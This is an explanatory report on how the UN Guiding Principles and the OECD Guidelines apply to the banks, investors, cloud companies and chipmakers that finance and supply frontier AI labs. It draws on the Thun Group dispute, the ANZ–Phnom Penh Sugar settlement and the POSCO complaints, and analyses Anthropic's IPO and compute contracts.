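# Human-rights due diligence for the financiers and suppliers of frontier AI

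## What do the human-rights standards ask, and who finances and supplies frontier AI?

Human-rights due diligence is the continuing process by which a company finds out how its business may harm people, acts to prevent or limit that harm, and accounts for what it has done. Two international standards describe it. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (UNGPs) are 31 principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are recommendations from governments to companies that work across borders. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, last updated them in 2023. Both standards cover a company's own conduct and its business relationships with clients, investees, suppliers, customers and partners, including those several steps down the chain.

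The standards cover business relationships, so they apply to the companies that finance and supply frontier AI labs. A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models; Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are the best-known American and British ones. Investors and banks provide the labs' capital, and cloud companies and chipmakers provide their computing power. Leaders of several labs have warned of catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or comparable harm across society. The UNGPs predate frontier AI and do not mention AI at all, and few later works address the two subjects together. Much of what a lab's bank or chip supplier should do under the standards therefore has to be inferred from their general terms.

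### Where the standards come from

John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, wrote the UNGPs as the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights, a post he held from 2005 to 2011. *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie, 2011) presented them as the final report of that mandate, dated March 21, 2011. The Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously the same year, according to *About This Interactive Version*, the introduction to an online edition by the nonprofit Shift. The UNGPs have three parts, which cover the duty of states to protect people, the corporate responsibility to respect human rights, and access to remedy. The second is the part that bears on financiers and suppliers.

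That responsibility applies to every company, whatever its size or sector, and covers all internationally recognized human rights. At a minimum, these are the rights in the International Bill of Human Rights, which include the right to life, so an AI catastrophe that killed people would fall within the standards' scope. The standards define an adverse impact as an effect that removes or reduces a person's ability to enjoy a right. A potential impact is also called a risk.

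In human-rights due diligence, "risk" means risk to people's rights, whereas a bank uses the word for risk to itself, such as an AI lab defaulting or a loan attracting bad press. Under the UN's official commentary on the Principles, a company may include human-rights due diligence in its ordinary risk management, provided that the process covers risks to the people whose rights are at stake as well as material risks to the company.

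Neither standard is law. The UN commentary distinguishes the responsibility to respect human rights from legal liability, which national law defines. The OECD describes its Guidelines as voluntary, though governments have committed to promote them. Legislators have since made some of these expectations legally binding.

### Cause, contribute, directly linked

Under Principle 13, a company should avoid causing or contributing to adverse impacts through its own activities, including omissions, and should address such impacts when they occur. It should also seek to prevent or mitigate impacts it did not contribute to, if a business relationship makes them "directly linked" to what it does or sells. This gives three tiers of involvement (causing, contributing and being directly linked). The 2011 text explains what each tier requires more fully than it explains the boundaries between them.

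A company causes an impact when its own acts or omissions are enough to produce it. If a tannery drains chromium into a stream its neighbors drink from and they fall ill, the tannery has caused their illness. Under Principle 19, it should stop the harm, or prevent it if nobody has fallen ill yet.

A company contributes to an impact when it produces it together with others, or when it helps or encourages someone else to produce it. Suppose a supermarket doubles an order on Friday and keeps the Monday deadline, knowing that the packing plant can only meet it by forcing its workers to stay all weekend. The plant imposes the overtime, but the supermarket contributes to it. The supermarket should end its contribution by changing how it places orders, and then use its leverage to mitigate any remaining harm.

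A company is directly linked to a harm when it has neither caused nor contributed to it, but a business relationship connects the harm to the company's operations, products or services. For example, a furniture chain buys tables from a workshop with a good record, and the workshop, in breach of its contract, subcontracts the sanding to a shed where children do it. The chain neither caused nor contributed to the child labor, but it is linked to it through the tables it sells. What the chain should do depends on its leverage over the workshop, how crucial the relationship is to the chain, how severe the abuse is, and whether ending the relationship would itself hurt people.

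Leverage is the ability to change the conduct of whoever is doing the harm. A company that has leverage should use it, and one that lacks it should try to build some, for instance by offering incentives or acting with others. If that fails, the company should consider ending the relationship, after a credible assessment of the harm that leaving may do. Practitioners call this last resort responsible disengagement. The UN commentary recognizes that some relationships are hard to leave because they provide something essential that the company can't reasonably get elsewhere. Even then, the more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change before it decides whether to leave. While it stays, it should be able to show its continuing efforts and be prepared to accept the reputational, financial or legal consequences.

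Severity combines scale (how grave the impact is), scope (how many people it reaches) and irremediability (whether anyone can put it right). Under Principle 24, a company that cannot deal with every impact at once should begin with those that are most severe or that delay would make irremediable. A catastrophe that killed a large part of the population would rank at the top on all three measures, though this is an inference from the definition, and the text gives no such example.

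A company's tier also determines whether it is responsible for remedy, which can mean compensation, restitution, an apology or a guarantee that the harm will not recur. Under Principle 22, companies that have caused or contributed to an impact should provide for remediation or cooperate in it. A company that is only directly linked to the impact has no such responsibility, though it may choose to take part. The distinction between contributing and being linked can therefore affect who pays large sums, which helps to explain why the position of banks is in dispute.

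Principle 17 describes the process that should reveal these situations before anyone is hurt. A company assesses its actual and potential impacts, acts on the findings, tracks whether its response is working, and communicates what it has done. It should start as early as possible in a new relationship, because the terms of a contract can raise or lower the risk. A company with too many business partners to examine them all may concentrate on the areas where the risk is most significant. A chip distributor with thousands of customers could fairly rely on that allowance. A cloud company would find it harder to use it to avoid examining one or two frontier labs that account for a large share of its order book. According to the UN commentary, due diligence will not by itself absolve a company from liability for causing or contributing to abuses.

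### The OECD's six steps and its guidance on AI

The OECD Guidelines match the UNGPs on human rights and extend the same method to other subjects, such as the environment and bribery. The OECD breaks due diligence into six steps:

1. Embed responsible business conduct in policies and management systems.
2. Identify and assess actual and potential adverse impacts.
3. Cease, prevent and mitigate them.
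4. Track implementation and results.
5. Communicate how the company addresses its impacts.
6. Provide for remediation, or cooperate in it, when appropriate.

Companies are meant to carry out these steps at the same time and keep repeating them. The list leaves open the larger question of how they would work for a catastrophic risk.

Unlike the UNGPs, the OECD Guidelines come with a complaints procedure. Governments that adhere to them run National Contact Points (NCPs), offices that promote the Guidelines and handle disputes. Any person or organization can bring a complaint (a "specific instance") to the NCP of a country where the company operates or is based. The conduct may have happened anywhere. The NCP offers mediation or conciliation. At the end it must issue a final statement and may add recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone or order compensation.

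In February 2026 the OECD published its Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI, which applies the six steps to the whole chain of companies around an AI system. It sorts these companies into three groups by activity. Group 1, "suppliers of AI inputs", includes financial institutions, venture capital and other providers of capital, as well as cloud and compute providers and semiconductor manufacturers. Group 2 covers companies that design, build, test, deploy or operate AI systems, so it includes the frontier labs. Group 3 covers companies in any industry that use AI systems in their own business. A company may belong to several groups and should adapt its due diligence accordingly.

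Given this guidance, it is hard for a bank or a chipmaker to argue that only developers need to carry out due diligence on AI. The guidance is less clear about what such a company should do. Most of the practical examples concern Group 2, and the OECD has deliberately kept the guidance "risk-agnostic", so each company must work out which risks have priority in its own circumstances. An investor who thinks catastrophe is a serious possibility can count it among those priorities. The guidance doesn't cover the minerals and components that go into hardware, which are covered by other OECD documents.

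### Who pays for the labs, and who supplies them

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to read because it recently went public and had to publish a prospectus. On November 18, 2026, it priced its initial public offering (IPO) at $83 a share for 980 million shares, and trading on the Nasdaq exchange began the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The sale came to $81.3 billion, the largest IPO in history. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led it and each underwrote 20.5 percent, committing to buy that share of the stock and resell it to investors. Each earned $113 million (Chittum, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO nets Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $113 million apiece*). JPMorgan and Citigroup underwrote 10 percent each and Bank of America 3 percent. Underwriters bring in other people's capital and do not expect to keep the shares, so counting them among the OECD's providers of capital is an interpretation,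 though a natural one.

Three of Anthropic's shareholders, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell it computing power. According to projections from the preliminary prospectus, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), Amazon would own 14.7 percent of the company after the IPO and Google 13.7 percent. Those projections assumed a price of $74 a share and a smaller sale, so the final percentages will differ somewhat.

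Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic carry little formal power. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, which generally have no vote. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board.

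Google and Amazon have also promised money in stages. In March 2026 Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares in Anthropic and to make up to $20 billion more available through 2030 (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Google also agreed to put about $10 billion into a private share sale alongside the IPO, which can reduce the later $20 billion by as much as $10 billion. Amazon bought about $5 billion of the same preferred shares and offered up to $15 billion more. The conditions Zinner describes are commercial. Most of Google's depend on Anthropic's revenue, and Amazon's depend on the delivery of computing capacity.

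Far larger sums flow the other way. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by early November Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. About 31 percent of this is minimum payments to three cloud companies, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists these payments as $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033. Anthropic can leave these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach, though it can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

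Anthropic has a looser arrangement with a competitor. It is renting computing capacity built on Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of xAI's owner, SpaceX, for up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027, so Anthropic may never owe the full sum.

Debt finances some of the hardware. Broadcom, a chip company, leases equipment to Anthropic and has committed to accept up to $42 billion in notes in place of cash rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the interest, normally 9 percent a year, is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describe a separate vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It carries about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom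 guarantees $29 billion. Lenders to such a vehicle indirectly finance a frontier lab, though the lab's name may not appear on the loan.

OpenAI's current shareholders are harder to identify. It has no public prospectus, so the list must be pieced together from investors' own statements. Microsoft, for example, put its stake at roughly 27 percent when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a listing (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*, 2026). By September its chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026), and the listing has since moved to the first half of 2027. OpenAI is now seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having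 lowered both targets when interest fell short (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) gives the best available total for OpenAI's computing contracts: $730.4 billion, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. This total is a rough estimate, because the tracker counts contracts at face value, even when that value is an upper limit, and its figure for Anthropic, $671.5 billion, is well below the total in Anthropic's own filing.

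Google DeepMind and xAI raise little money under their own names because each belongs to a larger company. DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, has been publicly traded for two decades and is financed by its shareholders and bondholders, including big index funds. In June 2026 Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). xAI's parent, SpaceX, went public the same month. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley earned roughly $100 million each from that listing, and they took the largest fees on both of the year's frontier-AI IPOs.

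| Financier or supplier | Instrument | Approximate sum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley | Underwriting of Anthropic's IPO, 20.5% each | $16.7bn each; fees of $113m each | Chittum |
| Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley | Underwriting of SpaceX's IPO | Fees of about $100m each | Chittum |
| Google | Anthropic preferred shares, March 2026 | $10bn, with up to $20bn more on conditions | Zinner |
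| Amazon | Anthropic preferred shares, April 2026 | $5bn, with up to $15bn more on conditions | Zinner |
| Google, Amazon, Microsoft | Minimum cloud spending by Anthropic | $121.3bn, $110bn and $44.9bn | Sean |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia-based capacity for Anthropic | Up to $120.5bn | Zinner |
| Broadcom | Notes covering Anthropic's equipment rent | Up to $42bn | Rijo |
| Lenders to a chip-leasing vehicle | Debt behind Google chips for Anthropic | $35bn | Cape Fear Advisors |
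| Oracle, Microsoft | Computing contracts with OpenAI | $300bn and $250bn | AIStockWire |
| Investors in Google | Planned fundraising for AI | $80bn | Axios |

The OECD's groups overlap heavily in this market. Google sells Anthropic cloud services, supplies it with chips and owns part of it, all of which are Group 1 activities. Google also builds rival models, which puts it in Group 2. SpaceX competes with Anthropic and rents it machines. A company in both groups would have to assess its own models and, separately, its relationship with the lab it supplies.

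Even identifying these relationships is difficult. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with the securities filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts and counted eighteen ties. The two companies named each other in only four. Nvidia appears in Anthropic's prospectus but did not name Anthropic in its own 2026 filings. The prospectus does not mention Akamai, a cloud company to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion.

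## Can a bank contribute to harm done by its client?

The UNGPs expect remedy only from companies that have caused or contributed to harm, so a bank that finances a frontier lab needs to know whether it has done either or is only linked to the harm. In 2017 a group of large banks and John Ruggie, who wrote the UNGPs, argued publicly over whether a lender can contribute to harm done by its client. By the end of that year the banks had conceded that it can, though only in exceptional circumstances.

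### The banks' paper and Ruggie's reply

The Thun Group is an informal group of bank staff who have worked since 2011 on applying the UNGPs to banking. Its members in 2017 included Barclays, BNP Paribas, Deutsche Bank and UBS. JPMorgan, now one of Anthropic's underwriters, also took part. In January 2017 the group published its *Discussion Paper on the Implications of UN Guiding Principles 13 & 17*, which dealt with corporate and investment banking.

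The banks argued that they would generally not cause or contribute to harm from a client's operations, because such harm does not occur as part of a bank's own activities, by which they mainly meant employment. On this view, a bank that refused to promote women would itself be responsible, but a bank that lent to a mine whose guards shot protesters would at most be directly linked to the shooting. The banks concluded that access to remedy, as the UNGPs describe it, did not apply to harm done by their clients.

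Within the linked tier, they ranked their involvement by what they called "proximity". It depended on the type of finance and on where in the client's business the harm occurred:

| What the bank finances | Where the harm occurs | The banks' classification |
|---|---|---|
| A specific asset, such as a road | At that asset | Directly linked, high proximity |
| The parent company, for general purposes | Throughout the client's operations | Directly linked, high proximity |
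| The parent company, for general purposes | At one subsidiary or asset | Directly linked, low proximity |
| One subsidiary or asset | At a different one | Not linked |

The banks held that greater proximity to a harm called for closer due diligence, but that neither proximity nor poor due diligence could turn a link into a contribution. They allowed that a careless lender might have failed to respect human rights and might suffer reputational or financial damage, but held that its carelessness would not bring it closer to the harm or make it responsible for the harm.

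On February 21, Ruggie (2017) replied in *Comments on Thun Group of Banks Discussion Paper* that he was "deeply troubled" and could find no basis in the UNGPs for the banks' central claim. The banks had merged causing and contributing to harm into one tier, then confined that tier to matters like employment. But the important question for a bank is usually whether it has contributed to a client's harm or is only linked to it, and the banks had settled that question by how they defined the tier.

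In Ruggie's view, contribution and linkage lie on a continuum. A bank's position on it depends on how far the bank enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, how far it knew or should have known about the harm, and the quality of any steps it took to mitigate it. The type of loan alone does not determine that position. Ruggie gave the example of a general corporate loan to a private prison company accused of severe abuses. The bank should investigate very thoroughly and, if it decides to lend, impose strict conditions. If it lends without doing either, it has moved from linkage to contribution, even though the loan is not for any particular prison.

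Ruggie objected that proximity made general loans look safe. This slightly oversimplifies the banks' scheme, which assigned high proximity to a general loan when the harm extended across the client's whole business, as it might at a prison company. But the banks still classed the lender as only linked to the harm, so his main objection holds.

Ruggie also found it odd that the banks in the paper's seven hypothetical cases gather information, press their clients and sometimes walk away, much as they would if they feared that doing nothing could make them contributors. He thought three of the cases could amount to contribution, depending on further facts: a toll road in Latin America, the stock-market listing of some African mines and a cement plant in Central America.

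### The UN human rights office's advice

In June 2017 the UN human rights office, OHCHR, explained the test in more detail in response to questions from BankTrack, which campaigns on what banks finance. OHCHR said a bank's "own activities" include its decisions and omissions involving third parties, such as providing financial services to clients. Lending is therefore one of the bank's own activities, and the bank can contribute to harm through it. This removes the textual basis for the Thun Group's argument.

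The office then gave a non-exhaustive list of factors for telling the tiers apart. A bank contributes to harm if it gives the client an incentive to cause it, for instance by advising the client to cut costs on an infrastructure project when the cuts make it much more likely that people nearby will lose their livelihoods.

A bank can also contribute by facilitating harm, which means helping create the conditions that allow someone else to do it. A bank can do this by financing a client when it knows or should know of a risk and does nothing to get the client to address it. Providing finance is not enough in itself. The quality of the bank's due diligence matters because a bank that doesn't look for risks will miss some it should have acted on, and good policies don't help if staff ignore them.

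Two of the office's examples distinguish contributing to harm from only being linked to it. In the first, a bank finances a project that clearly threatens to force people from their homes, and takes no steps to make the client prevent it. The bank may have contributed to the displacement. In the second, a bank is one of several lenders to a client that breaks agreed safety rules, against its own policies, and puts its workers' health at risk. This bank is only linked to the harm, but it should use whatever leverage it has once it finds out.

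OHCHR looked at a bank's conduct, rather than the outcome, to decide whether the bank had contributed to harm. It demanded considerable effort from banks but thought it unreasonable to judge them by outcome, because a bank would then have contributed to every harm associated with its finance, however careful it had been.

A bank can also go from being directly linked to harm to contributing to it after it has paid out the money. If it learns that a client is abusing people and for a long time takes no reasonable steps to address this, it could eventually be facilitating the abuse, and so contributing to it. Such steps include raising the matter with the client's board, persuading other lenders to join in, and making new finance conditional on a solution. The standards still apply to a bank that lacks leverage, although it can do less.

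A bank that has contributed to harm should provide remedy in line with its share of the responsibility, and the client remains responsible for its own share. The office declined to give a formula for the split. It also worried that if a willing bank paid for everything, the client would have a reason to deny responsibility. A bank that disputes having contributed need not provide remedy unless a court or another binding process requires it to, though it should cooperate in good faith with legitimate efforts to settle the complaint. In practice, the bank makes the first decision about its own tier, and it has a financial interest in the outcome.

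### What the banks conceded, and their best argument

More than 80 people, including bankers, campaigners and officials, met in Thun on June 19 to discuss the paper. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report of the Thun Group of Banks' annual meeting*, the banks accepted that they could contribute to harm through financial services but considered such cases rare. They agreed to clarify the paper.

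The Thun Group of Banks published the revision in December as its *Paper on the Implications of UN Guiding Principles 13b & 17* (2017). The banks wrote that certain financial services may reach the level of contribution "under exceptional circumstances". They also corrected their account of remedy, acknowledging that a bank linked to a harm may help remedy it but does not have to. But they left the question of when finance amounts to contribution outside the paper's scope. In *Banks and human rights*, written for BankTrack, Brightwell (2018) complained that the banks had reprinted the three case studies Ruggie had criticized and had not revised them.

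The banks' argument is stronger than this history suggests. The client decides what to do with the money, and a bank's influence is greatest before the deal closes. In one of the group's case studies, a bank helping to arrange a bond for an electronics company asks about forced labor among the company's suppliers. The other banks don't ask for more information. The client drops the bank that asked, and the abuse probably continues. The banks reasoned that if careful checks can fail to prevent harm, a bank's poor checks don't establish that it helped to cause the harm.

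A bank may argue that another lender would have financed the project on easier terms. Every lender in a competitive market can make this argument, and if it is accepted, nobody who financed the project is held responsible for the harm. The commercial pressure behind the argument is real, and the OECD's *Due diligence essentials for responsible banking and capital markets* (2026) acknowledges that a bank may lose clients if it demands more than its rivals do.

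By December the two sides agreed more than the tone of their dispute suggested. The Thun Group of Banks held that a bank with sound due diligence will in most cases only be linked to harm. OHCHR had already written that a bank that knows of a risk and takes reasonable steps to prevent it is, in principle, only linked. They still disagreed about whether inadequate due diligence could turn a linked bank into a contributor. OHCHR and Ruggie held that it could, while the Thun Group held that it generally did not.

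BankTrack thinks careless lending, or worse, is common. According to its *Steps forward and steps back on the road to access to remedy*, seventeen banks financed the Dakota Access Pipeline in the United States knowing that its route affected Sioux territory and put drinking water at risk. BankTrack is a campaigning organization and the banks might give a different account, but the example is useful because anyone could look up the route before the banks provided the money.

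### How large must a contribution be?

Under the OECD Guidelines, a contribution must be "substantial", which excludes minor or trivial ones. The UNGPs contain no such threshold. OHCHR thought the difference mattered little in practice, because conduct with only a trivial effect on the client would not have made the harm more likely, and so would not be a contribution anyway.

The OECD's threshold for contribution depends on the bank's effect on the risk, not the size of its loan. A bank with a small part of a large loan could meet the threshold by talking the client out of a safeguard, while a bank with a much larger part might not. The wording probably matters most when many banks each add a little to the risk. Under the UNGPs, a modest contribution still counts, and its size affects the bank's share of remedy. Under the OECD Guidelines, each of those banks could argue that it had not contributed.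 A complaint to an NCP about a lab's lenders would have to meet the stricter OECD wording.

The OECD's *Due Diligence for Responsible Corporate Lending and Securities Underwriting* (2019) turned the test into one that bank staff could apply. It adopted the substance of Ruggie's continuum, asking how far the bank increased the risk, how foreseeable the harm was and how far the bank's actions reduced the risk. Like the banks, the OECD expected that banks would be directly linked to most harm by their clients rather than contribute to it. It had found it hard to identify real cases in which general lending or underwriting gave a client an incentive to do harm.

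It was more specific about facilitation. A bank may have contributed in this way if three things are true together:

- The harm was foreseeable.
- The bank knew, or it was likely, that the client would use the money for its high-risk activities, or almost everything the client does carries a high risk of that type of harm.
- The bank provided the finance without adequate due diligence.

The OECD gives the example of a private security company that is widely reported to commit serious abuses in several of its largest operations. If a bank lends to the company without properly trying to change its conduct, the bank may have facilitated the abuses. The bank can show that it made reasonable efforts if it makes the company demonstrate adequate safeguards before lending to it.

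The OECD also gave banks a partial defense. A lender with thousands of clients may still have done adequate due diligence if it had valid reasons for not examining a particular client closely. This defense weakens over time, and a bank that provides new finance while the client leaves earlier harm unremedied may be facilitating that harm. The OECD added in a footnote that the link between finance and a client's activities may need a more nuanced analysis when the harm is "collective, diffuse and transboundary", such as climate change.

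### The payment over Phnom Penh Sugar

The best-known test of these ideas began in 2011, when the Australian bank ANZ lent $40 million to Phnom Penh Sugar, a Cambodian company that used the loan to develop a plantation and refinery. The loan figure comes from *ANZ bank issued rare rebuke by Australian oversight body*, published by Inclusive Development International, one of the two organizations that later brought a complaint against ANZ. *“Specific Instances” under OECD Guidelines* (Hughes-Jennett, Hood and Karaman, 2018) lists the allegations against the company, including forced evictions, arbitrary arrests, child labor and working conditions that led to deaths. Concerns about the company were already public when ANZ took it on as a client.

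In October 2014 Inclusive Development International and Equitable Cambodia complained to the Australian NCP on behalf of 681 families. According to OECD Watch, a network that tracks such complaints, they argued that ANZ had contributed directly to the company's illegal actions and should give up its profits. In its 2018 final statement, the NCP found it "difficult to reconcile" the loan with ANZ's own policies because the risks would likely have been readily apparent, according to the OECD's *ANZ Banking Group, and Inclusive Development International and Equitable Cambodia*. The NCP recommended better due diligence and a grievance procedure. It did not endorse the demand for the profits because it had no authority to recommend specific compensation.

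The two sides kept talking and reached an agreement in February 2020 with help from the Australian National Contact Point (NCP), whose *Follow Up Statement* (2020) includes the public part of the agreement. ANZ acknowledged that its due diligence had been inadequate and agreed to pay the communities its gross profit from the loan, while noting that it was not legally liable. The organizations later certified 1,096 families as eligible for the money, according to the *ANZ Settlement Final Distribution Press Release* (2021).

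This was the first known payment by a commercial bank toward remedying harm done by a corporate customer, and *Lessons from the ANZ-Phnom Penh Sugar Case* (2023) stresses that it remained unique and took a lot of effort. The payment does not amount to a ruling that ANZ had contributed to the harm. The NCP's follow-up statement did not assign the bank to a tier, and it described responsibilities "regarding remedy" broadly enough to cover linked companies too. Still, the facts closely fit the OECD's test for facilitation, because the harm was foreseeable, the bank financed a known project, and it admitted that its checks were inadequate. The amount ANZ gave up was what it had earned, not what the families had lost.

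### A general loan to a frontier lab

The OECD illustrated its tests with chemical plants, security contractors and infrastructure, so they can only be applied to a frontier lab by analogy. Suppose a lab's own tests show that its new model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. The lab releases the model anyway, with safeguards that its staff know to be weak, and someone uses it to make a pathogen that kills thousands of people. The lab has at least contributed to those deaths. The question for each type of deal is whether the lab's bank has contributed too.

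Suppose first that the bank had lent the lab $3 billion for general purposes. The bank would start out as directly linked to the harm, because the loan supported the whole company, including the people who built the model. Under the Thun Group's scheme, the link would probably have high proximity, since nearly everything a lab sells depends on a few models.

Foreseeability is easier to establish for frontier AI labs than for most borrowers. The leaders of several labs have publicly warned of catastrophe, and in 2026 the OECD named generative AI a key area of concern when venture capital finances new technology. The bank could fairly answer that a general warning about AI is very different from a test result about one model. But if the lab would have shown the result to any lender that asked, the bank should have known.

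The use of the money is more debatable. A general loan has no stated purpose, though a lab is likely to spend much of it on computing power to train and run models. The lab would deny that almost all its activities are high-risk, because most of its customers want help with code or correspondence. But the same model that helps those customers also explains the pathogen. For a lab with a single leading model, that seems enough to satisfy the OECD's condition, though a reasonable NCP could disagree.

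Whether the bank contributed to the harm would then depend on its due diligence. The bank would stay in the linked tier if it had read the lab's safety tests, paid an outside expert to review them, made the loan conditional on specific safeguards and followed up. It would move toward contribution if it had looked only at the lab's ability to repay, or had renewed the loan after a near miss without asking what had changed. A badly chosen loan condition could have the same effect. If the contract required the lab to launch its next model by a date that the bank knew was too early for the lab to finish safety testing, the bank would resemble the retailer in the OECD's guidance that sets a delivery date its supplier can meet only through excessive overtime.

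The comparison is harder when the lab belongs to a larger company. A general loan to Alphabet finances search, advertising and many other activities as well as Google DeepMind. Most of Alphabet's activities do not carry this type of risk, so the OECD's second condition would be hard to meet unless the bank had reason to think the money was going to frontier models. Two banks could therefore finance equally dangerous models but fall into different tiers because only one of the labs has a large parent company. Ruggie's approach reduces this disparity because it focuses on the nature of the risk rather than the type of loan.

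### A loan for the lab's data center

Now suppose the bank lends to a company that exists only to build one data center and lease it to the lab for fifteen years. The vehicle that leases Google's chips to Anthropic has a similar structure. Because the loan pays for a known asset, the bank can investigate that asset with established tools. The Thun Group pointed to the Equator Principles, a framework for managing environmental and social risk in project lending. The OECD has separate guidance for such deals, *Responsible business conduct due diligence for project and asset finance transactions* (2022).

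These tools work best for harm near the site. If the data center's gas turbines pollute the air in a neighboring district, the bank is as clearly linked to that harm as it would be if it had financed a polluting cement plant. It may have contributed to the harm if it accepted an environmental assessment that fell short of industry standards and understated the pollution.

The deaths from the pathogen are harder to connect to the loan. OHCHR requires a link between the financial product itself and the harm. Here that link would run from the loan to a building, then to the computers inside it, the model they trained and the stranger who misused the model. A long chain does not rule out a link, because the standards cover more than the bank's immediate client. It matters more whether the lab trained or ran the dangerous model in that building. The connection is strong if the lab is the only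 tenant and uses the site for training, but there is hardly any connection if forty companies share the building and the lab only keeps its payroll records there.

The bank's client is the builder, so the bank influences the lab mostly through the lease. Before lending, it could require a lease that obliges the lab to commission outside safety tests and report serious failures. Over a long loan, it would then have repeated chances to check. In the Thun Group's toll-road case, a consultant who visited after the loan was made found excessive overtime and inadequate sanitation, and the loan terms allowed the bank to insist on a revised plan. If a data-center lender with similar terms heard about the alarming test results and did nothing for a year, it would be moving closer to contributing to the harm.

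A bank that thought it was financing an ordinary building could reasonably argue that an ordinary assessment of a data center does not cover what the tenant computes. That defense is much weaker if the bank's own credit file describes a training site for the lab's next frontier model.

### Underwriting the lab's shares

An underwriter has much less time to act. In the Thun Group of Banks' mining case, the bank arranges for an independent consultant to visit the African site, requires a plan for better labor practices, and has the company publish its commitments in the prospectus. The group held that the bank's direct link to any harm ended when the shares were launched, because the company had no further contractual obligation to the bank.

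That rule is convenient for a lab's underwriter, because the lab will spend the proceeds over several years and may not produce a dangerous model until the third year. OHCHR's emphasis on conduct suggests a different reading, in which the bank is responsible for what it knew and did when it brought the shares to market, regardless of when the harm occurs. On that reading, an underwriter cannot make up later for a careless share offering, though it also has less opportunity than a lender to gradually become a contributor to harm.

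The OECD advises banks to identify the risks and agree on what the client will do about them before the offering launches. The leading banks have more responsibility for this, since they normally have more time and better access to information than banks with a smaller role. The "should have known" standard would therefore be more demanding for a bank that led the offering than for one that underwrote 3 percent. The smaller bank may use the leaders' work, but it should assess for itself whether that work was adequate.

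An underwriter could contribute to harm through some kinds of advice. If it urged the lab to cut safety staff to make its profit margin look better to investors, and the cuts left the pathogen safeguards weak, it would have encouraged the harm, much as in OHCHR's cost-cutting example. Pressing the lab to release the model before the share sale could have the same effect. An underwriter that instead made the sale conditional on an independent test, and withdrew when the lab refused, would not be linked through the offering to any later harm.

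Disclosure is a harder case. The OECD encourages underwriters to have clients describe human-rights risks, and their plans for addressing them, in the prospectus. Investors can hold the lab to a published plan. If the prospectus only warns that the lab's models could kill people, it informs buyers of the shares but does nothing for the people at risk. The warning also makes it difficult for the bank to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the danger, because its own lawyers will have read it.

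## What is a minority shareholder responsible for?

After the underwriters have sold a company's shares, thousands of investors own it, most with well under 1 percent each. An investor that small can't choose the directors or give the managers orders. At first it was unclear whether the standards covered such investors, because the OECD Guidelines describe business relationships in terms of partners and suppliers and don't mention shareholders. In 2013, a dispute over a steel plant in India largely settled that a small shareholding is a business relationship, and that it usually makes the investor directly linked to harm the company does.

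### The POSCO complaints

POSCO, a South Korean steelmaker, planned a plant in Odisha, India, that would make 12 million tons of steel a year. In October 2012 four campaigning groups complained that the plant would displace more than 20,000 people and that POSCO had not properly consulted them. The groups also complained about two of POSCO's investors. One was the Dutch pension fund ABP, together with APG, which manages its money. The other was Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), the arm of Norway's central bank that runs the country's oil fund. According to the Norwegian NCP's *Final Statement* (2013), NBIM owned 0.9 percent of POSCO and held shares in 7,427 companies. The groups wanted both investors to press POSCO harder and to publish their conditions for staying invested.

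The three countries' NCPs each handled the complaint against their own country's company and reached different results. The Korean NCP closed the case against POSCO in June 2013. According to the OECD, the NCP thought the allegations concerned the conduct of the provincial government in India, which was for Indian courts to judge.

Two weeks earlier, the Norwegian NCP had found that NBIM breached the Guidelines by refusing to cooperate and by having no strategy for responding to human-rights risks other than child labor in its holdings. NBIM had argued that the Guidelines did not apply to minority shareholders, and the NCP said NBIM had answered none of its 32 questions. NBIM's *Complaint regarding POSCO* says instead that NBIM answered questions and cooperated, even though it thought the NCP should have rejected the complaint.

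NBIM's work on child labor weakened its case. Every year it reviewed public information on about 500 companies in each of its risk areas and checked whether those most exposed to child labor had adequate policies. The Norwegian NCP considered this a good model for other rights. The NCP accepted that NBIM could not study every company before buying shares, particularly when following an index. But it expected NBIM to concentrate on the countries, products and companies where harm was most likely and most severe, and to investigate grave allegations when it heard of them.

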